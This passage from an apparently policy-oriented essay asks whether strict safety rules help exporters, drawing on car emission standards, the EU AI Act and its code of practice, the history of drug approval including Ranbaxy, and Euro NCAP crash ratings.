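Saikawa also tested whether adopting a standard helped a country export, using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size, wealth and distance apart. Exporters with standards sold roughly twice as much to countries that also had them as to countries that did not. (Saikawa gives an increase of 120 per cent, but the published coefficients imply about 98.) The advantage shrank as standards spread. Each doubling in the number of countries with standards went with a fall of about 16 per cent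 in exports between any two countries. Early adopters therefore had the most to gain, much as the regulating country in McQuade and colleagues' model loses its lead when another country copies it.

One result hints that reputation matters. After adopting an emission standard, lower-middle-income countries exported more cars even to countries that did not require one. Saikawa suggests that adopting the standard showed other developing countries that these exporters could build cars with catalytic converters. But the estimate is based on a small number of such exporters, and it is hard to believe its implication that an exhaust limit increased their exports more than tenfold.

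California's influence looks much weaker outside the car market. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied industry spending on pollution control in American states between 1977 and 1994. They found that California played at best a minor role in other states' policies, and its immediate neighbours did not appear to follow it at all. This spending depends largely on how factories operate, so the result fits the distinction between product and process standards, although the study did not set out to test it.

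### Access to a market, not admiration

Rules can spread this way even if nobody admires the country that makes them. The Chinese carmakers who fought the European limits had to meet them once they became Chinese law, and a carmaker that thinks an American limit is absurd must still obey it to sell cars in America. A large market has this power as a buyer, while the reputation argument is about a country's own exports.

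A small country with an excellent reputation therefore cannot use this channel by itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on AI regulation in the United Kingdom, warns that companies might leave the British market rather than meet a requirement they do not already meet elsewhere. It recommends that Britain align its rules with existing international commitments and with the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems. Small countries can gain influence by aligning their rules, since several together may add up to a large market, as Perkins and Neumayer point out. But they then have to agree on a rule, and none can gain much by being known as the strictest.

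The commercial benefit may also go to foreign firms. German carmakers gained from tighter European limits because they already had the technology, but if a large importer of AI sets a strict rule, the firms best able to meet it may all be American. The rule could make their products safer for everyone without helping the importer's own developers commercially.

### The forecast for AI

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the EU's version of this influence the Brussels Effect. The effect is de facto when companies choose to apply EU rules outside Europe, and de jure when other governments copy them. The best-known example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, many multinational firms found it more efficient to adopt GDPR-style standards everywhere than to manage different privacy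 rules in each country.

In August 2022, two years before the EU's AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the Act would probably have both effects. They reasoned that Europe was too large a market for the big American technology companies to abandon, and that EU rules would be stricter than other countries' rules, which both effects require. The EU also had capable regulators, and customers elsewhere might take compliance with EU law as a sign that a product was trustworthy. Demand for some products was fairly inelastic, meaning customers would keep buying if compliance raised the price or removed a feature. Finally, some AI products would be expensive to build in two versions, because the developer would have to change something basic early on and then maintain two sets of software. This cost is F in the inequality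 above.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the de facto effect was likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, which firms sell internationally, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Other governments might copy the EU's law because they thought it well made, because the EU promoted it through trade rules and international bodies, or because companies that already complied would find a matching law at home cheap to follow. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy parts of it.

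By contrast, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted that the Act would have important effects on some markets but that Europe alone would not set a comprehensive international standard.

Much of the forecast is still untested because it mostly concerned "high-risk" uses of AI, such as medical devices, and the EU has since postponed the requirements for those systems. The rules that already apply are for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Siegmann and Anderljung thought these rules might spread too, although the draft law they studied barely covered such models.

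### Who signed the EU's code, and why

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Trading up depends on the threat of losing a market, and under the AI Act that threat is only a few months old.

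A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety chapter is for the few developers whose models could cause large-scale harm. Those developers must test a model before release and report the results, as well as any serious incidents, to the Commission's AI Office.

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's AI code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer is on the list.

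Most of the leading Western developers have therefore promised to follow a European safety procedure, but they had legal reasons to. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that refused to sign still had to obey the Act. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. The signatures are good evidence that firms want to keep selling in Europe, but they provide little evidence about whether customers prefer safer models.

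### Does the model change, or only the paperwork?

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement about whether EU terms will spread beyond the EU. Some researchers think companies can divide AI compliance by market more easily than they could privacy compliance. Under the GDPR, firms rebuilt the systems that stored and processed data, and had little reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere, give European customers a full set of risk documents, and give everyone else the minimum. Keeping two levels of documentation costs very little compared with the model itself.

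The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself. A developer that trains a model to be less willing to help with a biological weapon, for example, would have to pay to produce a second version without that training. If so, the code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

Both arguments can be right about different parts of the code. F is high for safety work that goes into training, and serving the trained model to one more customer outside Europe adds little to c, so it makes sense for the developer to offer one version everywhere. F is close to zero for a document, or for a feature that the developer can switch off by country. This suggests that the most valuable safety measures may also be among the most likely to spread, if the EU requires changes to the model. If the AI Office accepts a well-written report about an unchanged model,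 customers in other countries gain little.

The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, but some of these summaries are missing even in Europe. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that many of the published summaries were very hard to find. OpenAI, for example, had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act. Summaries that few Europeans can find are unlikely to change what buyers in Brazil or Japan know.

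Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, suggests that the AI Office could require a standard summary of every safety evaluation, stating which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then use the summary without ordering new tests. Developers would have a reason to prepare one set of documents for all countries if that cost less than preparing a separate set for each. The main obstacles Christoph identifies are a shortage of qualified evaluators and the lack of agreed testing methods.

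It is also hard to tell which safety practices the EU has caused. Several of the largest signatories are based in California, where Senate Bill 53 of 2025 imposes duties about catastrophic risk on developers of very large models. Some had safety policies before either law existed. A company that publishes the same safety framework everywhere may be following EU rules, California's rules or its own plans.

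The AI Act may regulate more of developers' work than an ordinary product standard would. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that it can cover models that a company uses internally and never releases to the public. The EU would then be using access to its market to influence how developers work, whereas the car rules did not attempt to influence how carmakers worked. Such a rule is harder to enforce, because an inspector can test the exhaust of an imported car but cannot examine a model in a Californian data centre without the developer's cooperation.

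### Products that reach Europe late or not at all

A strict rule does not improve a product that the seller keeps out of the market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 per cent of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For the UK the figure was 7 per cent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

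GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially rules about training on personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, though its data end before enforcement began. The effect on European users also looks smaller than the percentages suggest. Delays became less common over time, and the UK never had to wait for the highest-ranked model. The EU waited for it once, for 71 days, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was delayed, but software developers could use the model from the same day as in America. Companies mostly chose to comply and stay, as the trading-up argument predicts for a large market.

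Apple, by contrast, announced in June 2026 that Siri AI, its redesigned voice assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in Europe that year, although it would be available there on Macs and Vision headsets. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that would have required it to support rival assistants. Apple had designed an intermediary program through which competitors could use the same features, and offered to introduce it over 18 months. The Commission rejected that offer, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. Apple had also withheld its AI features from European iPhones in 2024.

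The Digital Markets Act promotes competition, not safety, and the account of the negotiations comes mostly from Apple. The case still shows how easily a software company can sell different versions in different places. MacRumors reported in *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026) that Siri AI was also absent from China at launch. Apple could switch the feature off by region and device, whereas a carmaker might need a separate factory for Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung had guessed in 2022 that much of the Act would have no strong de facto effect abroad.

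Trading up also assumes that the exporter's own government lets it sell, because a large market has less power over a supplier that cannot freely sell to it. GovAI found no public model that developers had delayed or withheld in Europe in the first five months of 2026, but developers offered several of their most sensitive models only to selected organisations. US export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw both its widely available Fable model and the restricted Mythos. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than European regulation. The EU had to wait three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

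### Which governments copied the law

Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance and strategies in place on 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier AI developer. Sixteen of them addressed at least three of four topics: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were legally binding. Only the EU and South Korea had binding economy-wide rules that required developers to assess large-scale risks. No jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated.

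South Korea's law resembles the EU's in some details. Both can cover a model because of its capabilities, while nearly all other jurisdictions rely on a written description of the technology. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would impose duties on developers, but none had passed as of July. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats the Chilean bill as a substantial imitation of the EU law. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

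Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. Similar wording also does not prove that one government copied another. The forecast of a de jure effect looks too optimistic so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* observes that other governments have borrowed the phrase "trustworthy AI" but have not yet adopted the EU's rules. It attributes this to the cost of compliance before launch, which falls heavily on start-ups, and notes that Japan and the UK let companies release products first and monitor them afterwards. A serious AI accident could still make the European approach more attractive.

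The second half of Vogel's argument, that exporters bring foreign rules home, fits the United States worst. Germany's government took its carmakers' readiness as a reason to press for stricter European limits. The US federal government, by contrast, has opposed American states' attempts to regulate the most advanced AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. It has also used its own market as leverage against European rules. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief from American tariffs to changes in the EU's digital laws. That link would give European carmakers and other exporters outside the AI industry a reason to ask the EU for weaker AI rules.

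## Strict drug approval as a national advantage

Matheny mentions medicines in both versions of his testimony, and they are probably the best historical case for the idea that tough safety rules can build a leading export industry. The economist L. G. Thomas made this case in *Implicit Industrial Policy* (1994), which compares Britain, whose drug companies became world leaders, with France, whose companies fell behind. British companies had to satisfy demanding independent scientists before they could sell a new drug, while French companies faced much easier approval. Thomas thought it also mattered how each government paid for drugs. Cockburn, Henderson and colleagues later gave a similar account of the United States, Britain and Japan in *Pharmaceuticals and Biotechnology*.

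### How tougher rules reshaped the industry

In the early 1960s doctors found that thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women had taken, caused severe birth defects. Several governments responded by tightening drug approval. Since 1938, American companies had needed to show that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within sixty days. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 ended this automatic approval, required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked, and gave the FDA control over testing on people and advertising claims. Britain set up a committee of independent academic experts in 1964 and made its rules stricter in 1971.

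The development cost per new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972, according to an estimate cited in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas. The share of drugs entering human trials that reached the market fell from about a third in the 1950s to less than a tenth after 1962.

Much of this cost is the same whether a drug sells in one country or fifty. Suppose a company expects a minor variation on an existing medicine to earn $5 million at home. The project is worth doing if development costs $1.2 million, but not if it costs $11.5 million. A drug that could earn $5 million in each of ten countries is worth developing in either case. Higher costs therefore favoured companies that could invent drugs to sell in many countries, and hurt those that relied on small products for their own market.

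Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, show how quickly the American industry changed. They count only compounds that no company had sold before:

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs launched | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies launching at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of new-drug sales | 24% | 25% | 49% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 27% | 24% | 26% |

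The four largest companies doubled their share of new-drug sales, while their share of the whole market hardly changed. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) used British trends as a comparison to isolate the FDA's effect. Smaller American companies suffered severe losses in research productivity, but the largest apparently gained because they faced less competition.

Britain had a similar experience after 1971, according to Cockburn and colleagues, who draw on Thomas. The number of new drugs fell sharply, and several smaller, weaker companies left the market. Companies launched fewer minor products for Britain alone, and the strongest gradually turned their research towards more ambitious drugs for the world market.

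Japan's rules instead encouraged companies to license foreign drugs. Before 1967, a company could sell a drug there without new trials if another country had approved it and an accepted official reference book listed it. Foreign companies could not apply for approval themselves, so Japanese companies made good money by finding promising foreign drugs and buying the rights to sell them. Japan had the world's second-largest drug market, but when Cockburn and colleagues were writing, only one Japanese company, Takeda, ranked among the top twenty worldwide.

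### Selection or reputation

Strict drug approval changed which companies survived and what they learned to do. A company that has to run large controlled trials at home gets good at running them and can use that skill to win approval elsewhere. This does not require foreign doctors to prefer a medicine because it is British, whereas in McQuade and colleagues' model, a quality floor raises profits because foreign buyers pay more for the country's goods. Neither Thomas's thesis nor the later account measures a premium buyers paid for a drug's nationality.

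Grabowski and Vernon report that American companies' share of British drug sales declined after 1962, which is some evidence against such a premium. The decline would be odd if the new American law had made foreign buyers trust American medicines more. It isn't conclusive, because Britain was then paying higher prices for drugs that companies had developed in British laboratories.

Foreign companies could also meet the American standard. *European Policies Influencing Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Burstall, 1991) explains that most research-based European companies planned their trials to satisfy the FDA, because the American market was too valuable to miss and had the most rigorous rules. They ran their most important trials in countries whose medical practice resembled America's, particularly Britain and Scandinavia, and then prepared each country's application from one master file. Britain's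 closeness to the American standard brought it clinical research, but a Swiss company that used British hospitals benefited as much from the results as a British one.

Germany is a problem for the thesis. Cockburn and colleagues rank its approval process among the less demanding, yet they name German companies among those that dominated the industry after the war. Evidently a country could have a strong drug industry without a strict regulator at home, at least if its companies started with good chemists and could prove their drugs to a foreign regulator.

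Company reputations did matter. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued to Congress in 1973 that economists blamed the 1962 law for too much of the fall in new drugs. He said thalidomide would have made doctors warier of new drugs "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", and that a large company would have hesitated to risk the reputation of its existing products on a doubtful new one. If he was right, a visible disaster would have made companies more careful even without regulation.

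### Money, science and patents

The United States led the drug industry before 1962, when it began requiring companies to prove that a drug works, so that requirement cannot have created the lead. The 1938 safety rules, however, were already in force. *Techno-nationalism and capability development in the global pharmaceuticals industry, 1918–1970* (Godley, Buckley and Joseph, 2025) cites a count in which American companies made 61 per cent of the world's new, patented drug discoveries between 1941 and 1963. It traces this lead to the Second World War, when the government organised more than twenty companies to mass-produce penicillin and insisted that they share what they learned. Merck had 35 researchers in 1941 and more than 500 by 1945. Companies from that programme dominated antibiotics in the 1950s.

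Britain's rise also began before 1971. From 1957 the National Health Service let companies charge more for a new drug for three years, to recover the cost of research they had done in Britain. Godley and colleagues, who reconstructed some of their figures from incomplete company records, estimate that British-owned companies increased their research spending from about £5.5 million in 1961 to £24 million in 1970, when it made up 80 per cent of the industry's total. By the early 1970s a new drug took eight to ten years to develop, so most of the British successes of that decade must have come from research begun before the 1971 rules.

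Safety rules still matter in this version, because the British requirements of 1964 made research more expensive. Several foreign companies closed or quietly scaled down British laboratories that had not produced enough to earn the higher prices. British companies, whose main laboratories were in Britain, stayed and expanded. Price and regulation seem to have worked together, since the health service rewarded ambitious research and the safety rules made modest research a poor investment.

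French companies faced easier approval and lower prices. Burstall describes an industry that the government had protected from foreign competition in its early years and that depended heavily on sales in France and its former colonies. Successive governments then kept prices so low that they barely covered the cost of innovation, although companies that invested in research in France were offered substantially better prices. These other handicaps make it hard to say how much French companies lost by having an undemanding regulator.

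American companies also drew heavily on public science. By 1995 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, was spending about as much on research as the whole American drug industry. Cockburn and colleagues looked at 21 of the most important drugs introduced between 1965 and 1992, and found that companies had developed only five with essentially no help from publicly funded research. Patents mattered too. Japan did not allow patents on medicines themselves until 1976, and Italy not until 1978, so companies there had more reason to find new ways of making existing drugs than to invent new ones.

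Strict approval also protected American companies from cheap copies. Until 1984 a company had to run its own extensive human trials before it could sell a generic, an unbranded copy of a drug whose patent had expired. These trials added little to safety, because patients and doctors already had years of experience with the drug, but they kept competitors away. Generics had only 2 per cent of the American market in 1980. Some of the industry's profit from regulation therefore came from a lack of competition, much as the US Department of Justice had feared would happen with Michigan's tart cherries.

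Cockburn and colleagues admit that nobody can say precisely how much of the industry's success came from any one policy. The comparison covers only a handful of countries, and each changed several policies within a few years. Strict approval probably helped companies that were already strong by pushing them towards better drugs. A government that copied only the approval rules, without the research funding or the prices, might well have ended up with fewer companies and nothing to replace them.

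### The drug lag

Critics of the 1962 law have mostly worried about patients who had to wait for useful drugs, or never got them. The economist Sam Peltzman made the first careful estimate of this harm in 1973. He used demand for medicines up to 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have launched without the law. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), he predicted 41 a year, but companies actually launched 16. American launches also fell by 54 per cent relative to Britain's.

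Peltzman found little sign that the fall in launches had spared consumers useless drugs. Drugs that the American Medical Association judged ineffective took a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. He concluded that the law's net cost to consumers was about the same as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their prescriptions.

Grabowski and colleagues object that Peltzman's method attributes every change after 1962 to the law. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, toxicology had become more sophisticated and expensive, and some scientists thought researchers had already found the easy drugs. They compared America with Britain, because a worldwide shortage of ideas would affect both countries. Research costs per new drug rose in both, but more in America, and the economists estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled the American cost.

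British patients began to get many American-discovered drugs before Americans did. Of the American-discovered drugs that reached Britain in 1960–62, two thirds were already on sale in the United States. Of those that reached Britain in 1972–74, about two thirds either went on sale in the United States later or were still not available there when Grabowski and Vernon were writing. This delay became known as the drug lag.

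Strict drug approval can send business abroad even if a country's companies prosper. American law prohibited the export of drugs that the FDA had not approved, so a company that wanted to sell an unapproved drug abroad had to make it there. Before 1966 fifteen large American companies first tested almost all of their new compounds at home, but by 1974 they were testing about half of them abroad first. Most of their research spending stayed in the United States, but the foreign share had doubled in a few years. Large multinationals could get around the law by operating abroad, which gave them another advantage over small domestic companies.

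A 1992 law gave the FDA more money to work faster by charging drug companies fees for reviews, and the agency accepted performance targets. Mulligan cites research that found the reforms benefited patients and innovators with little loss of safety, though researchers disagree about whether faster reviews led to more serious side effects. Mulligan also considers a drawback of slow approval that earlier studies had left out. People waiting for an approved treatment may use an unproven one that the FDA doesn't regulate, as many did before the first COVID-19 vaccines.

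### When other countries rely on a regulator

A strict regulator can itself become well known. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that much of the FDA's influence rests on what scientists, doctors, companies and politicians think of it. The agency became famous for its handling of thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept asking for better evidence from the company that wanted to sell the drug in the United States, so the agency had still not approved it when doctors discovered that it caused birth defects. Other governments later adopted the FDA's methods, including its system of testing drugs in successive phases.

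Carpenter's approach also helps to explain the drug lag. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, everyone can see the mistake, but most victims of a delayed drug never find out that it would have saved them. An agency that cares about its reputation will therefore tend to approve drugs too slowly, and the same caution that makes foreign regulators trust it can harm patients at home.

The World Health Organization (WHO) used to refer to "stringent regulatory authorities", but it now has a formal way to identify regulators that other countries can rely on. To become a WHO Listed Authority, a national or regional regulator must meet WHO's requirements in a benchmarking exercise and then a performance evaluation (WHO, 2025). PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas, counted 39 agencies on the list after Britain and Japan joined.

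WHO approves agencies for specific tasks rather than declaring a whole country trustworthy. The entries WHO (2025) published that July cover medicines and vaccines separately, and name the tasks each agency does well enough, such as authorising products, inspecting factories and overseeing trials. Each listing also has a renewal date about five years later. An importer can therefore see what WHO has checked.

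Approval by a listed regulator mainly saves an exporter time. A small country's officials can use the existing review instead of assessing the whole product again, and an agency that buys medicines for poor countries can treat the approval as evidence of quality. The approval doesn't oblige anyone to buy the product or pay more for it. In its list for medical devices, WHO (2026) leaves responsibility for decisions with the regulators and purchasing agencies that use the list.

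The list is also a poor guide to which countries have successful drug companies. It includes the regulators of Bulgaria and Cyprus. France's regulator joined in 2024, a year before Britain's, although Thomas had used France as the example of failure. If many countries meet the same standard, an exporter needs to meet it to compete but gains no advantage over exporters from the other countries that do.

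### Ranbaxy and the foreign inspector

Ranbaxy, once India's largest drugmaker, shows what can happen to an exporter whose home regulator has little credibility abroad. The company could sell generic medicines in the United States because it had FDA approval, even though American buyers had no particular reason to trust Indian oversight. In 2005, a former employee, Dinesh Thakur, told the FDA that Ranbaxy had been inventing test data.

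In September 2008 the FDA stopped imports of more than thirty Ranbaxy drugs from two Indian factories. The following February it announced that one of the factories had falsified data in drug applications, and it stopped reviewing applications that relied on that factory's data. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges in 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million. By early 2014 the FDA had blocked two more of the company's Indian factories from supplying the American market, so Ranbaxy had to supply it from a plant in New Jersey. Sun Pharmaceutical, a rival Indian company, took over Ranbaxy in 2015.

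Ranbaxy could keep selling drugs in India throughout, but this did not help it in America, because no certificate from an Indian official could replace the FDA's. The News International has reported that neither India's regulator nor Pakistan's was on WHO's list. An exporter in this position can still build a large foreign business by submitting to inspection by a respected foreign regulator, as Ranbaxy did for years. But if that regulator loses confidence in the exporter, it has no regulator at home whose approval will be accepted abroad.

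A regulator's good name can also lead buyers to trust a product more than the checks behind it justify. The FDA had approved Ranbaxy's drugs based on data the company supplied, and it took an insider to expose the fraud.

### What AI lacks by comparison

A drug trial measures an endpoint, a result the researchers choose before they start, such as how many patients are alive after a year. Officials in another country can read the trial and understand what it found. General-purpose AI models have no comparable test. People use the same model to write software, discuss their health and run a business, and its developer may change it after the evaluation. Testers can measure how often a model helps with a set of dangerous requests, but governments have not agreed on which requests to use or what failure rate is acceptable.

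Drug companies also need approval before they sell a drug, but even the EU's AI Act does not make developers wait for the Commission's approval before they release a general-purpose model. A developer can win customers before any official has judged the product. Government institutes test some models before release, but no government's test result has the standing that FDA approval has among drug regulators.

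Medical AI is closer to the drug model because many countries regulate diagnostic software as a medical device. In July 2026, WHO named twelve device regulators that may become listed authorities. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* that regulators elsewhere can refer to a listed authority's reviews. A company that sells software for reading X-rays might eventually benefit from this much as a drug exporter does. The arrangement would not cover a general-purpose chatbot that people ask about their symptoms.

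Strict approval might also improve the AI industry less than it improved the drug industry. It pushed drug companies away from minor local products and towards the world market, but the leading AI developers already sell worldwide. The effect might be greater among small vendors, many of which would probably close.

Drug companies could afford long trials partly because patents kept competitors from selling copies. Burstall estimates that a new medicine typically had eight to twelve years of patent protection left when it reached the market. A rival may release a better AI model within months, so a long approval process could use up most of the time in which a model is worth selling. Customers unwilling to wait could often download an unapproved model from another country, which is much easier than importing an unapproved drug.

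## What makes a safety rating or label believable

A hospital that can't test an AI system itself may still rely on someone else's test. A certification mark is a label or rating that a third party gives to products or firms that pass its test. Unlike drug approval, most marks are voluntary, and firms seek them because they expect customers to care about them. Like labelling in McQuade and colleagues' model, a mark lets a firm keep more of the reward for improving its product, because buyers can tell the firm apart from its rivals.

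A buyer learns more from a test result the better the test predicts how the system behaves in use. Suppose half of the AI systems on sale are safe, and a test passes 90 per cent of the safe ones and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones. A system that passes then has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. If the test instead passes half of the unsafe ones, the chance falls to 64 per cent. Buyers also need results they can easily compare, because a 300-page test report is of little use to someone choosing between five products.

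The tester has to be independent of the seller. Unusually good evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

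Cheating also has to cost more than it earns. If a false mark brings a firm a gain G, the chance of discovery is d and the loss on discovery is L, the firm profits from cheating when

G > d × L

If a firm can gain $10 million by cheating and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the loss from being caught has to exceed $200 million to deter it. A famous company might lose that much in sales of its other products, but a small vendor can close and start again under another name.

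### How a car earns its stars

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) probably comes closest to meeting all these conditions. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support it. Carmakers can pay for tests of their own models, but Euro NCAP selects the cars, so a manufacturer can't send in a specially strengthened one. In its best-known test, which it used for more than twenty years, a car hits a deformable barrier at 64 km/h with 40 per cent of its front. Dummies inside record the forces on the head, chest and legs.

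*How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) describes Euro NCAP's early scoring, in which a car could earn up to 16 points in the frontal crash test and 18 in the side crash test. Star levels were eight points apart. From 2000, a car with 32 points or more could earn a fifth star, but none had done so by May of that year. The scoring was meant to reward manufacturers for exceeding the legal minimum.

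Euro NCAP has kept making five stars harder to earn. Since 2009 its overall rating has combined the protection of adults, children and pedestrians with technology that helps prevent crashes. The electric Renault Zoe earned five stars in 2013 and none in 2021. The tests had become stricter, and Renault had also replaced a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest.

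### Whether the stars predict injuries

Lie and Tingvall checked the ratings against Swedish police reports of two-car crashes from January 1994 to March 2000. Comparing the two drivers in the same crash removes many differences in speed and road conditions. For each group of cars, the researchers divided the number of injured drivers in those cars by the number in the cars they collided with. For severe and fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.92 for two-star cars (135 to 146) and 0.61 for three-star cars (127 to 208).

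The researchers concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer in severe crashes than cars with two stars or no rating. Some of that advantage came from weight, since three-star cars were heavier on average and heavier cars do better in collisions. After the researchers removed the effect of weight, the risk ratios were 0.89 for two stars, 0.75 for three and 0.70 for four, which reduced the advantage over two-star cars to 16 per cent for three-star cars and 21 per cent for four-star cars. The four-star group also contained only 59 severe cases. Star ratings made no clear difference for minor injuries.

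*Developments in car crash safety*, by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, reports a much larger Swedish study of 202,360 two-car crashes. The risk of death was 40 per cent lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, give or take 16 percentage points. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 22 per cent lower, and the risk of permanent impairment was 42 per cent lower.

Lie and Tingvall warn that this evidence, which concerns groups of cars, does not prove that any particular model's rating is right. Manufacturers that take safety seriously may do well both in the tests and on the road, but a car designed only to pass might do well in the tests alone. Lie and Tingvall recommend watching real accidents for signs of such cars. Sweden could do this because its police and hospitals keep detailed records of crashes and the models involved.

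The stars also predict harm to people outside the car. *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results* (Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues) compared cars with one and two stars for pedestrian protection on roads with speed limits of up to 50 km/h. Pedestrians hit by the two-star cars had a 17 per cent lower average risk of any lasting impairment, and a 38 per cent lower risk of an impairment of 10 per cent or more.

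Combining the passenger and pedestrian scores gives the carmaker a commercial reason to protect pedestrians. A buyer who wants five stars to protect their family also rewards the carmaker for fitting a softer bonnet, perhaps without knowing it. An AI rating could do the same by requiring a developer to prevent misuse before it can earn the top grade for reliability. This might be the most useful lesson from the car example, because few customers would pay for misuse prevention on its own.

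### Stars, sales and Chinese cars

There is less evidence that the stars affect sales. In *How important is vehicle safety in the new vehicle purchase process?* (Koppel, Charlton and colleagues, 2008), new-car buyers surveyed in Spain and Sweden ranked safety information such as Euro NCAP ratings above price and reliability, but people may well overstate how much they care about safety when a researcher asks. The Rover 100, a small British car, did so badly in the first tests in 1997 that its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within the year. However, the design dated from 1980 and was near the end of its life anyway. Carmakers behave as if the stars matter, since they advertise them and redesign cars to get them.

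Chinese carmakers did very badly in crash tests when they entered Europe. In 2005 the German motoring club ADAC crash-tested a Landwind, an off-road vehicle made by Jiangling, and concluded that the driver would have had no chance of survival. Two years later the Brilliance BS6, a large saloon, earned one star in an ADAC test. Pictures of the crushed cabins did a lot to convince people that Chinese cars were dangerous.

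China started its own rating programme, C-NCAP, in 2006. Its offset crash test initially used a speed of 56 km/h, compared with Euro NCAP's 64 km/h, so the same car would hit the barrier with about 30 per cent more energy in the European test. European buyers had little reason to care about the Chinese rating. In 2013 the Qoros 3, a saloon from a new Chinese company, became the first Chinese car to earn five Euro NCAP stars, and by the end of 2022 several Chinese brands had earned five stars, including BYD and Nio.

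These companies improved their country's standing by submitting to a foreign test, much as Ranbaxy had entered the American drug market through the FDA. Each rating applied to one car model, so a German driver could trust a BYD without trusting Chinese regulators or other Chinese carmakers. The cars improved along with buyers' opinions of them, because advertising can't help a car pass a 64 km/h crash test.

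Qoros sold almost nothing in Europe despite its five-star safety rating, and the Chinese brands that did better there also had low prices and good electric cars. A good rating probably removed a reason to refuse a Chinese car. That is less valuable than having buyers pay more for safety, but it may still decide whether a country can export at all.

### What happened with environmental labels

Energy Star, the American government's label for efficient appliances, is pass-or-fail. From 2008, to qualify, a full-size refrigerator had to use at least 20 per cent less electricity than the legal maximum. If the law allowed 500 kilowatt-hours a year, the cut-off was 400. A manufacturer with a design that used 410 had a good reason to cut it to 400, but going from 400 to 350 would win no more customers among those who looked only at the label.

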